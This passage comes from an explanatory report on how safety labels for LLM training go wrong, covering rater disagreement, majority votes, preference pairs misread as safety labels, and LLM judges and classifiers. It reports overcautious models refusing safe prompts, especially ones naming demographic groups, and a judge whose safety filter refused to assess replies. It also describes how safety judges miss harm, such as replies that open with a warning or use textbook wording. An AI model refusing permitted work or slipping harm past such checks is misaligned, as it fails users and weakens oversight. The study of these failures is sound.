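However, kappa can understate how reliable raters are. When nearly all items have the same label, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. With 98% agreement, for instance, kappa would be 0.96 if each rater marked half the replies safe, but it is only 0.49 in the example above. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, therefore reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance and was 0.91 for decisions about which test items to keep.

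In the example of the 1,000 replies, AC1 would be 0.98. That shouldn't reassure a developer worried about false-safe labels, because the 20 disputed replies are the ones that matter. For rare harms, checking how often a second rater confirms a flag is more useful than relying on any single score.

None of these measures can detect an error that all the raters make. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a dataset of text and images, two raters chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.51% of 27,819 labels. A model's independent assessment differed from theirs in 932 of the cases where they agreed. The researchers sent these cases for a further decision, along with the raters' 4,032 disagreements. The model may have been wrong in many of the 932 cases, but a review of only the raters' disagreements would not have included any of them.

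### Majority votes

A common safeguard is to have three raters label each reply and keep the majority label. Suppose each rater misses 10% of unsafe replies, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two raters miss the reply or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. In the earlier example of 3,000 unsafe conversations, false-safe labels would fall from 300 to 84.

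That calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If all three raters miss the same 10%, the majority also misses 10%, so the two extra raters don't help. Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of the unsafe conversations use slang that none of the raters knows, and each rater independently misses 5.3% of the others. Each rater still misses about 10% overall, but the majority now misses 5.8%, or about 173 conversations. Hiring more raters who don't know the slang cannot bring the rate below 5%.

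Majority voting can make labels less accurate. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of missing a veiled threat, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 misses it 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority label more consistent, but makes it more accurate only if most raters would label that kind of reply correctly.

Something like this may have happened in DICES. Trust-and-safety experts, from the team that writes guidelines for raters, also labelled its 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority of the crowd chose "safe", while the opposite happened in only 4%. More than 100 people had rated each conversation, so occasional slips should have cancelled out. The conversations came from attempts to provoke the chatbot, so the 30% is not a typical error rate for safety data.

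Raters' blind spots are harder to offset when a few people do most of the work. At one stage of Anthropic's data collection, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Extra raters help most if they make different mistakes from the existing raters, for instance because they speak another dialect or have medical training. An LLM judge also helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the human raters.

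### Whether disagreement is error

Calling the crowd wrong in those DICES cases assumes that the experts were right. Aroyo and colleagues are wary of that assumption, arguing that safety depends on social and cultural circumstances and that developers should not automatically treat differences between raters as bias to remove. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) add in *GRASP* that a majority vote marginalises minority views. If only people from the group that a reply insults recognise the insult, the few "unsafe" votes are accurate, but the majority vote produces a false-safe label.

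Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether demographic groups in DICES had distinct views. They divided the agreement among each group's members by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. They shuffled the raters' demographic details many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a result.

White men had the highest ratio, 1.26. The researchers attribute these raters' agreement with one another to a strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". That ratio and one result for Latine women were the only DICES findings in the main analysis that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. Only nine of the raters were White men, so the difference may not hold for White men in general.

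Age and gender on their own made no significant difference in that analysis. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that younger raters were more likely to mark conversations as unsafe, and that ethnicity mattered mainly in combination with gender or the severity of the harm. The two findings on age are compatible, since younger raters can be stricter on average without agreeing on which conversations are unsafe.

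Later studies of AI-generated images also found differences between groups of raters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), ethnic groups differed significantly on whether an image was harmful to the rater personally, but differences between demographic groups were smaller when the question was about harm to others. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image of a person with schizophrenia that some groups scored 1, near the harmless end of the scale, and others scored 4, "completely harmful". Those groups were defined by a combination of ethnicity, age and gender, so each may have contained very few raters, and one unusual rater could have determined a group's score.

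Some disagreements between raters can be treated as errors because the developer's written policy determines the correct label. If the policy forbids instructions for making a weapon and a reply contains them, "safe" is the wrong label whatever the rater's background or values. A rater may think the policy is too strict, but the label is supposed to record whether the reply breaks it. A model trained on the wrong label will learn to give weapon instructions regardless of why the rater chose it.

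Clear rules also seem to reduce disagreement. The raters in *CourtGuard*, who applied a written policy, had an average kappa of 0.79, while Prabhakaran and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.2 in DICES. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of rules, because DICES raters also answered specific questions about harm, and because *CourtGuard* mostly used replies to deliberate attacks on a model, which are probably easier to judge. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that the correction for chance is too severe for a crowd as large as that in DICES, where other measures showed much higher agreement.

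A written policy may not match what most people mean by "unsafe". The DICES criteria cover political opinions and the promotion of brands or celebrities as well as dangerous content. Some of the conversations that only the experts marked as unsafe may have broken the rules on opinions or promotion without seeming harmful to the crowd. The crowd's "safe" labels are still wrong under the policy, but training on them is much less worrying than training on a threat that was labelled safe.

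Some disagreement between raters comes from error, and some is sincere. Weapon instructions have a correct label under almost any policy, but a poem mocking a politician may not, and forcing a single label on it discards information about whom it offends. Aroyo and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. Asking raters which rule a reply breaks, as DICES and *BeaverTails* do, is a useful start. If one rater names a violation that the others overlooked, a reviewer can check the reply against that rule instead of counting votes.

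### Inferring who is paying attention

Careless raters should be easier to identify than sincere dissenters, but the usual methods rely on test questions or repeated items. A company can't easily use those when ordinary chatbot users choose between two replies to their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one reply from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's reply more often, while users who click at random will choose each about half the time. In their model,

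P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. If μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, the estimate of η is 0.5. This estimate would be very unreliable for a user who made only a few choices, so the method combines each user's record with an estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. The company can then drop the least attentive users without checking any individual label.

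Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, with 400 users making 50 comparisons each in the main experiments. An attentive choice was the reply that a reward model scored higher, and a careless choice was random. They then trained a model with DPO on either all the data or only the data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original model by one to six percentage points in four tests. It made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

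The experiments used general preference data, and applying the method to safety labels would be harder. The simulated careless users made only random errors, so the experiments did not test how the method handles blind spots. The main version of the method also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user with unusual preferences can look careless. A more basic problem arises when users judge replies to their own requests, because someone who asked for a message to make their brother cry may read both replies attentively and choose the crueller one.

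## Errors made when ratings are turned into training labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message that will make their brother cry, and it offers two. One calls him useless, and the other calls him and his children useless. A careful rater correctly picks the first as less harmful. If a developer then marks that reply as "safe", it has a false-safe label even though the rater made no mistake.

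These errors arise when a developer uses raters' answers to one question as labels for a different question. Better raters can't prevent them, and they are systematic because the developer applies the same conversion rule to every example. The table lists four of these conversions.

| What the rater judged | How the developer reads it | When the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This reply is less harmful than the other | This reply is safe | Both replies are harmful |
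| This reply is less helpful than the other | This reply is unsafe | The reply is merely dull, or is a refusal |
| How severe the harm is, on a scale | Safe below a cut-off, unsafe above it | Mild harm falls below the cut-off |
| How harmful the whole conversation is | Every exchange in it is equally harmful | Only some exchanges are harmful |

### "Less harmful" read as "safe"

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) has many pairs in which both replies are harmful. In its "harmless" part, raters tried to provoke a chatbot and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The conversation then continued from that reply. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, warn that this steers conversations towards harm and is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". After a few turns the chatbot may already have agreed to help, so both of its next replies can be bad, but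 the rater still had to pick one.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* reproduces such a pair. The user claims to be a detective who wants to frame a homeless man for murder. In the rejected reply, the assistant suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. In the chosen reply, it asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. A rater could reasonably call the chosen reply less harmful, but it is still unsafe.

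To find out how common this is, the researchers hand-labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless part, about 4,200 in all. They checked only whether the assistant had refused to go along with the provocation, and did not question the raters' ideas of harm.

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The assistant did no harm because it failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
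- **Harmful (43.7%).** The assistant gave an explicit answer to the provocation or expressed a harmful opinion.

If a developer read "chosen" as "safe", 43.7% of the labels in the pool would therefore be false-safe, about ten times the 4.3% in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations.

Only one person labelled each conversation, so the individual labels are not very reliable. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement between the two rounds was only 0.50 (kappa). They disagreed, for instance, about a reply that mildly criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. But the overall proportions barely changed, with 162 conversations marked harmful in one round and 170 in the other, so the 43.7% figure is more reliable than any single label.

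The problem also occurs outside Anthropic's data. The same audit reports that annotators of the BeaverTails dataset marked 45% of its preferred replies as harmful. Unlike Anthropic's data, BeaverTails has a separate safety label that developers can use to identify these replies.

### What models learned from the data

The researchers then trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, which had no earlier safety training that could affect the results. They trained one version of each model on only the "helpful" part of the dataset, a second on the whole dataset, and a third on the whole dataset except the examples whose prompts contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often the models refused safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

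| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
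| OPT | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmless part of the dataset made the models refuse unsafe prompts much more often, but some of these refusals were feigned confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur in "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question". Pythia gave that answer when asked how to terminate a contract. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% for the helpful-only version. One would expect this if 44.5% of the chosen replies were failures to answer, because the models learned to produce the nonsense that raters had rightly preferred to abuse.

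Refusal rates also differed between demographic groups. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older".

Part of the explanation is where the terms occur in the training data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harmless part, where people were provoking the chatbot and the chosen reply was often a refusal or a confused answer, while "old" and "young" are more frequent among the ordinary requests in the helpful part. A model can therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of a hostile prompt. Removing the prompts with identity terms, about 4% of the training data, lowered refusals for almost every term, which supports this explanation.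 It also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts.

### "Less helpful" read as "unsafe"

In the helpful part of the dataset, about 73% of the total, raters asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful reply. "Rejected" here means only that the reply was less useful, and most rejected replies are harmless, such as a vague recipe. But if the request is harmful, the more helpful reply may be the one that complies, in which case a refusal is labelled "rejected".

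Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. A developer who used helpfulness choices as safety labels could therefore get more labels wrong than by guessing at random.

Kumar and colleagues looked for both of these misreadings. They had GPT-4o-mini mark each reply as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini marked 82.2% of the chosen replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected replies in HH-RLHF as safe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%).

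Mislabelling appears less widespread than these figures suggest, judging by Kumar and colleagues' own percentages, although they describe the PKU labels as "effectively inverted". The filter kept 16.0% of the PKU pairs and 8.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Assuming it removed pairs for no other reason, the share of every combination can be calculated from these percentages.

| Judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
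|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the pairs in the last row are inverted. In PKU-SafeRLHF, nearly all the discarded pairs have two harmful replies, so the label "less harmful" may well be right, and the only error is to read it as "safe". In HH-RLHF, most of the discarded pairs have two safe replies. A model learns little about safety from these, but it doesn't learn to do harm.

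The composition of the HH-RLHF sample explains much of this. Kumar and colleagues used only single-turn conversations and say that "rejected" means less helpful, which is true only of the helpful part of the dataset. Anthropic collected about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons from conversations of any length, so at least 5,000 of the sample's 49,388 pairs must come from the helpful part. The real number is probably far higher, since a typical conversation supplied about four comparisons and only the first is single-turn.

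But their example doesn't fit their explanation. In it, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The chosen reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one declines. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* lists the same request among the prompts from the harmless part, where "rejected" means more harmful. The rater therefore seems to have either made a slip or seen no harm in a reply that said "Sure" without giving the address.

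For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same replies, as well as single preferences that weigh one against the other. Kumar and colleagues don't name the columns they used, but they describe the chosen reply as the safer one, which suggests the harmlessness preference. They also don't compare the judge's verdicts with the dataset's own safe-or-unsafe labels.

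A developer who reads those labels can see when both replies in a pair are unsafe. The 82.2% therefore measures the errors a shortcut would cause, not the annotators' errors. The figure may not hold for the whole dataset either, since the main version Ji and colleagues released has about 164,000 pairs, nearly four times as many as the judge evaluated.

All these verdicts came from one judge. Kumar and colleagues checked it against human labels on 200 replies and found 93% agreement, but those replies came from the models in their experiments, not from the two datasets. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge rated a reply safe that people considered unsafe. If it made similar errors at the same rate on the datasets, the true share of unsafe chosen replies in PKU-SafeRLHF is higher than 82.2%, and the true share of safe rejected replies in HH-RLHF is lower than 87.2%.

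The judge marked 6.6% of the chosen replies in HH-RLHF as unsafe, whereas the hand-labelled audit found 43.7%. If the harmless part supplied 27% of the sample, as it does of the full dataset, and all the unsafe replies came from there, about 24% of the chosen replies in that part would be unsafe. That is closer to the audit's figure. The remaining gap may arise partly because single-turn conversations end before a rater's choices can steer them towards harm, and partly because the auditors counted any reply that went along with the provocation as harmful, while the judge applied a policy on four kinds of content.

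### Splitting pairs into single conversations

Zhu and colleagues needed individual labels for their classifiers, so they split up each pair of conversations in Anthropic's harmless data. They labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". They also added the last reply of each conversation as a separate entry with the same label, because the two conversations usually differ only in that reply.

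The resulting labels seemed to contain no information about whether a conversation was harmless. The researchers estimated, by comparing the labels of similar texts, that a conversation had about a 50% chance of being labelled "harmless" whether it was harmless or not. Two classifiers trained on the labels were right 49.7% and 50.3% of the time.

When the researchers kept the pairs together and recorded only which conversation was worse, their method flagged just 5.4% of the labels as possible errors. Llama 2, trained on the pairs, predicted the raters' choices 63.7% of the time. Llama 2 is larger than the two classifiers, so the comparison isn't exact, but the raters' choices clearly contained information before the pairs were split.

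Splitting a pair of conversations into separate training examples labels one "harmless" and the other "harmful", whatever they contain. If both are harmful, one is wrongly labelled harmless, and if both are harmless, one is wrongly labelled harmful. Both labels can be correct only if one conversation is harmful and the other is harmless.

The audit gives a rough idea of how many labels this makes wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 43.7 of the chosen conversations are harmful, the rate the auditors found, and that the rejected conversations in those pairs are harmful too. Then 43.7 of the 200 labels are wrong, or 22%. If the rejected conversations in the other 56.3 pairs are all harmful, the total stays at 22%. If they are all harmless, their "harmful" labels are also wrong, and the total rises to 50%.

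The true figure probably lies between these, so the estimate of pure chance is probably too pessimistic. The method assumes that similar texts belong to the same class. But two conversations can be identical until the end, where the assistant refuses in one and complies in the other, and correct labels on them would look like noise. The classifiers may have failed for a related reason, since they had to tell apart long texts that differed only in their last few lines.

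### Cut-offs and copied labels

Anthropic's red-teaming data has about 40,000 conversations, each rated on a five-level scale. Zhu and colleagues counted the bottom two levels as harmless and the other three as harmful. A slightly harmful conversation that a rater correctly put at the second level was therefore labelled harmless, which is wrong for any developer whose policy forbids that harm. The same would happen with PKU-SafeRLHF if a developer treated every reply below "moderate" harm as safe, because that would include replies with minor harm.

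A cut-off also makes labels near it unstable. Zhu and colleagues labelled a large collection of online comments by the share of raters who objected to each one, counting a comment as toxic from a share of 0.3 and as obscene from 0.1. Suppose that 40% of readers would find a comment toxic, that ten people rate it, and that three objections are enough to label it toxic. Even if every rater reports their view accurately, there is a 17% chance that fewer than three object and the comment is labelled harmless.

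Comparisons can also lose information about severity. Bai and colleagues let raters record how strongly they preferred a reply, but used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A choice between two silly answers about alphabet soup therefore counts as much as one between two answers about a violent crime. Both subjects occur in the data, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

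After applying the cut-off to the red-teaming data, Zhu and colleagues also split each conversation into single exchanges and gave every exchange the whole conversation's label. One of the errors they list as caught by their method is an exchange labelled "harmful" in which a user says they need help coming up with a plan, and the assistant asks what kind of help and says it is happy to assist with almost anything. The plan presumably turned out to be a bad one later in the conversation.

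This conversion mostly produces false-unsafe labels. If 1,000 harmful conversations have four exchanges each and the assistant does harm only in the last, copying each conversation's label to its exchanges marks all 4,000 as harmful, although 3,000 are harmless. False-safe labels arise when the cut-off and the copying combine. If an assistant refuses three times and then gives one dangerous hint, a rater could fairly give the whole conversation a low harm score. The cut-off would turn that score into a "harmless" label, and copying the label would mark the hint as a safe reply.

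### When a relative label is good enough

One defence of comparisons is that preference training uses them as relative, not absolute, labels. The losses for reward models and DPO depend only on the difference between two replies' scores, so a pair of harmful replies is correctly labelled as long as the less harmful one is marked "chosen".

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* offers some support for this. The researchers gave three models prompts known to elicit toxic text and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of the prompts after training on the helpful part alone, but for only 16% after training on the full dataset. The other two models also improved, though less. The models evidently learned something useful from the harmless part, even though so many of its chosen replies were harmful.

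However, a correct comparison between two harmful replies doesn't specify how often the model should refuse. Suppose a model refuses to insult the brother 90% of the time and gives the milder and crueller insults 5% of the time each. A developer trains it on this pair until the milder insult is nine times as likely as the crueller one. The model might then still refuse 90% of the time, giving the milder insult 9% of the time and the crueller one 1%. Or it might refuse only 50% of the time, giving the milder insult 45% of the time and the crueller one 5%. The DPO loss on this pair is the same in both cases, so the developer needs other pairs, in which a refusal is preferred to an insult, to rule out the second outcome. In Kumar and colleagues' PKU sample, the judge found one safe and one unsafe reply in only about 16% of pairs.

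The defence fails altogether when the developer fine-tunes on the chosen replies before DPO, because SFT trains the model to imitate all of them. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* used this common procedure, with one pass of SFT on the chosen replies followed by two of DPO. If 43.7% of the chosen conversations in the harmless part are harmful, its models were first trained to reproduce roughly 18,000 harmful conversations.

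DPO then starts from whatever behaviour the model learned in SFT. It may correct some of that behaviour, but a pair in which both replies are harmful does little to help. The experiment can't show how much harm the SFT stage did, because the researchers didn't test the models between the two stages or repeat the training without the harmful replies.

A developer can avoid pairs in which both replies are harmful by starting with safety labels and building the comparisons from them. Kumar and colleagues did this with BeaverTails, which has several labelled replies to each prompt. They paired every safe reply with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt, for a total of 45,175.

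Converting safe and unsafe labels into preference pairs is logically sound, since a safe reply is always less harmful than an unsafe one, but it multiplies any error in the original labels. If a prompt has five replies marked safe and five marked unsafe, they form 25 pairs, and a single unsafe reply mislabelled as safe is the "chosen" reply in five of them.

After ordinary DPO on the BeaverTails pairs, a Llama 3 model without its original safety training gave harmful answers to 72.2% of test requests. The same model trained on the 10,931 pairs that had passed the judge's filter did so for about 22%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. This is plausible, but those pairs also cover only 4,617 different prompts, and the 72.2% comes from a single training run. The judge that filtered the smaller dataset also graded the test answers, which would favour models trained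 on that dataset if the judge's criteria for harm were at all unusual.

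## Errors made by automatic judges and safety classifiers

Having people read every reply in a large dataset is too expensive for most developers, so they leave much of the labelling to LLM judges and safety classifiers. This avoids the errors that human annotators make when they are tired or rushed, but when a single model labels everything under one set of instructions, its errors are likely to be systematic.

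### From a written policy to a label

Automatic labelling starts with a written policy on what counts as harmful. An LLM judge gets the policy and the text to label in its prompt, and writes a verdict. A safety classifier has usually learned its policy from labelled examples, and it produces a score, such as a 90% probability that a reply is unsafe. The developer sets a threshold that turns the score into a label.

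The choice of threshold alone can create false-safe labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that updates its score after every token of a reply. It marks the reply unsafe if the score reaches 0.975 once, or 0.70 on two tokens in a row. A reply that scores 0.69 throughout is therefore labelled safe, even though that score means it is more likely to be unsafe.

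People may then check a sample of the labels. *ProGuard* (2025) labelled about 87,000 texts and images by a majority vote among models, and people who checked 300 of them agreed with more than 90% of the labels. However, a type of harm that makes up 1% of the data would appear only about three times in such a sample, so the check could easily miss that the models mislabel every example of it.

### How WildGuardMix got its labels

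The difficult prompts that Ferrao and colleagues relabelled came from WildGuardMix. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated most of that dataset's prompts artificially, some harmful and some harmless, and told several language models to refuse or comply with each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled the results on three questions, and the team recategorised items whose labels didn't match what they had intended.

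To check GPT-4's labels, the team collected human votes on 500 items. The table compares the results with how well people agreed with each other on a separate test set of 1,725 prompts and replies.

| Question | GPT-4 labels that matched the human vote | Agreement among people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 92% | 0.55 |
| Is the reply harmful? | 82% | 0.50 |
| Did the model refuse? | 95% | 0.72 |

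GPT-4 did worst at judging whether the reply was harmful, the label that matters most for fine-tuning. If the 82% agreement with people holds for all 35,642 artificial prompt-reply pairs in the training set, people would dispute about 6,400 of the reply labels. Some of those would be safe replies that GPT-4 labelled unsafe, and in other cases GPT-4 may have been right and the people wrong.

The training set also includes 1,888 prompts from real users, with labels based on OpenAI's moderation tool. When Rao and colleagues tested that tool on their own test set, it had an F1 score of 12.1 for detecting harmful prompts, against 87.9 for GPT-4. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. Some of the 944 user prompts labelled harmless are therefore probably harmful, though these 944 make up only about 1% of the training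 set and come without replies.

### Harm that judges tend to miss

LLM judges often seem to accept replies that open with a warning and then give harmful content anyway. Such replies were the most common reason for disagreement in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which AI safety institutes from several countries compared an LLM judge's labels with human ones in ten languages. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The reply explained what a test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it as factual and noted the warning, but the human rater rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

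Dry technical wording may have a similar effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on whether a reply contained real harmful knowledge. A dangerous answer written like a textbook contains little of that language, and recognising the danger may take expertise that the judge lacks.

Automatic judges can miss harm caused by what a reply leaves out. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) read one judge's verdicts on answers about subjects such as credit scores and visa extensions. Many of these answers made a prediction without any caveat, and the judge often did not flag the omission, although its instructions covered warnings. It marked one English answer as safe but marked the Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking a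 warning.

A classifier can learn to ignore the reply and judge only the prompt. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was usually enough to predict the label. Lenin and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Such a classifier would tend to miss a harmful answer to an innocent question. Further training on 106,043 replies designed to correct this problem, followed by averaging the old and new weights, raised HaloGuard's mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

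Judges are also less reliable in some languages. In the safety institutes' exercise, the judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These figures include errors in both directions and come from a single run with few raters per language. The training data is one likely cause. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), multilingual safety data consists largely of machine-translated English, which would contain few local insults or euphemisms.

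*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that two classifiers built for multilingual use missed harmful content most often in English.

### When the judge's policy differs from the developer's

A label can be correct under one policy and wrong under another. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* relabelled BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA with a safety classifier called Granite Guardian, because the labels in the three datasets followed different criteria. The relabelled data was meant for training separate correctors for six types of harm, such as profanity and social bias.

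Relabelling the type of harm may leave unsafe examples labelled safe. The researchers had already used the original safety labels to choose the corrections in BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, so any errors in that choice could remain.

A mismatch also arises when a dataset gives each exchange several labels and the developer needs only one. If a user makes a harmful request and the chatbot refuses, WildGuardMix labels the prompt harmful and the reply harmless. A single label for the whole exchange could reasonably be harmful or harmless. *CourtGuard* attributes many of the disagreements between its verdicts and WildGuard's labels to this ambiguity.

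### Measured error rates

Three studies provide enough detail to calculate both kinds of error. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge's labels on 270 replies. *SARSteer* (2025) did the same with 500 replies from models that accept audio. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used 855 replies from AI agents that remember earlier tasks.

| Study | Unsafe replies marked safe | Safe replies marked unsafe | Unsafe share of the "safe" pool |
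|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 29% |
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) | 1% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 2 of 177 (1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) | 0.4% |

The first study reports a miss rate of 9.6%, which it describes as one violation in ten. That figure is the 26 misses divided by all 270 replies, including the safe ones. The study's other percentages imply that about 195 replies were unsafe, so the judge missed 13% of the unsafe ones.

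The last column matters most for a developer who fine-tunes on every reply the judge labels safe. The figure in the first row is high partly because the dataset had far more unsafe replies than safe ones. If only 10% of the replies had been unsafe, about 1.7% of those the same judge labelled safe would be unsafe.

The other two judges erred heavily towards caution. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false alarms were replies that clearly refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. But in *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies. For a model called Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced this to about five to one. Another judge in the study leaned towards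 false alarms. A developer therefore can't assume that judges in general are too strict or too lenient, and changing the prompt may change a judge's balance of misses and false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It compares the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels for 6,642 replies that four chatbots gave under deliberate attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing.

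That result probably doesn't apply to ordinary training data. The researchers included only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, because labelling everything would have cost too much. This left out most of the easy refusals and every harmful reply that judge had missed. The study shows that judges struggle to separate real harm from false alarms in hard cases, but we can't use it to estimate a false-safe rate for a normal dataset.

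Agreement between automatic judges also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges assess 300 answers on regulated advice and automated decisions, and 56 answers to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges' verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched 74% of the time in English, but agreement corrected for chance was −0.04, slightly worse than random. For the answers about violence, crime and similar subjects, the figures were 92% and 0.60. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it at all, while the other judges were more lenient.

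The study had no human labels to compare against, so it can't show which judge was right. The higher agreement on violence and crime may also overstate the judges' reliability, because most of those answers were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise.

### Judges compared with human raters

Human raters disagree too, so perfect agreement with them is an unfair standard for a judge. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five LLM judges with that of three trained people on 500 replies. The two votes matched 92.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. The kappa among the three people was only slightly higher, at 0.84. GPT-4's score of 82% on harmful replies in WildGuardMix also looks better given that the human annotators on that project had a kappa of only 0.50.

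Automatic judges can be inconsistent even when they follow the same instructions for every item. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this by rewriting each piece of advice in ten ways, for instance more formally or with the conclusion first. The safety verdicts matched between 78% and 99% of the time, depending on the judge. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because a few of the rewrites made the advice more forceful. Even the highest figures don't show that a judge is accurate, since one that marks nearly everything safe will always seem consistent.

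Automatic labelling is much faster than human labelling. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which about twelve annotators labelled 29,048 items over six months for a safety dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. At least three people labelled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on one graphics processor, so it could score the same number of 300-token replies in under an hour. It also spares people from reading the material, which Nvidia assigned only to people who volunteered for it, with regular meetings to check that they were coping.

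Automatic labels cost little, so it is easy to add more judges, but the judges may make the same mistakes as each other, just as human raters do. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were right on 51% to 59% of a balanced set, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those replies would have been about the same as on the full set. Some of the human labels on those replies may have been wrong, which would exaggerate the effect. But the study also found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with people.

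A judge can also fail to return any verdict. One of the judges in *UDHRBench* had a built-in safety filter that blocked it from assessing some replies, most often those that violated human rights. A developer who drops the unlabelled replies would lose many useful examples of harm, while one who keeps every unflagged reply as safe would give the harmful ones false-safe labels.

### How errors pass from one dataset to the next

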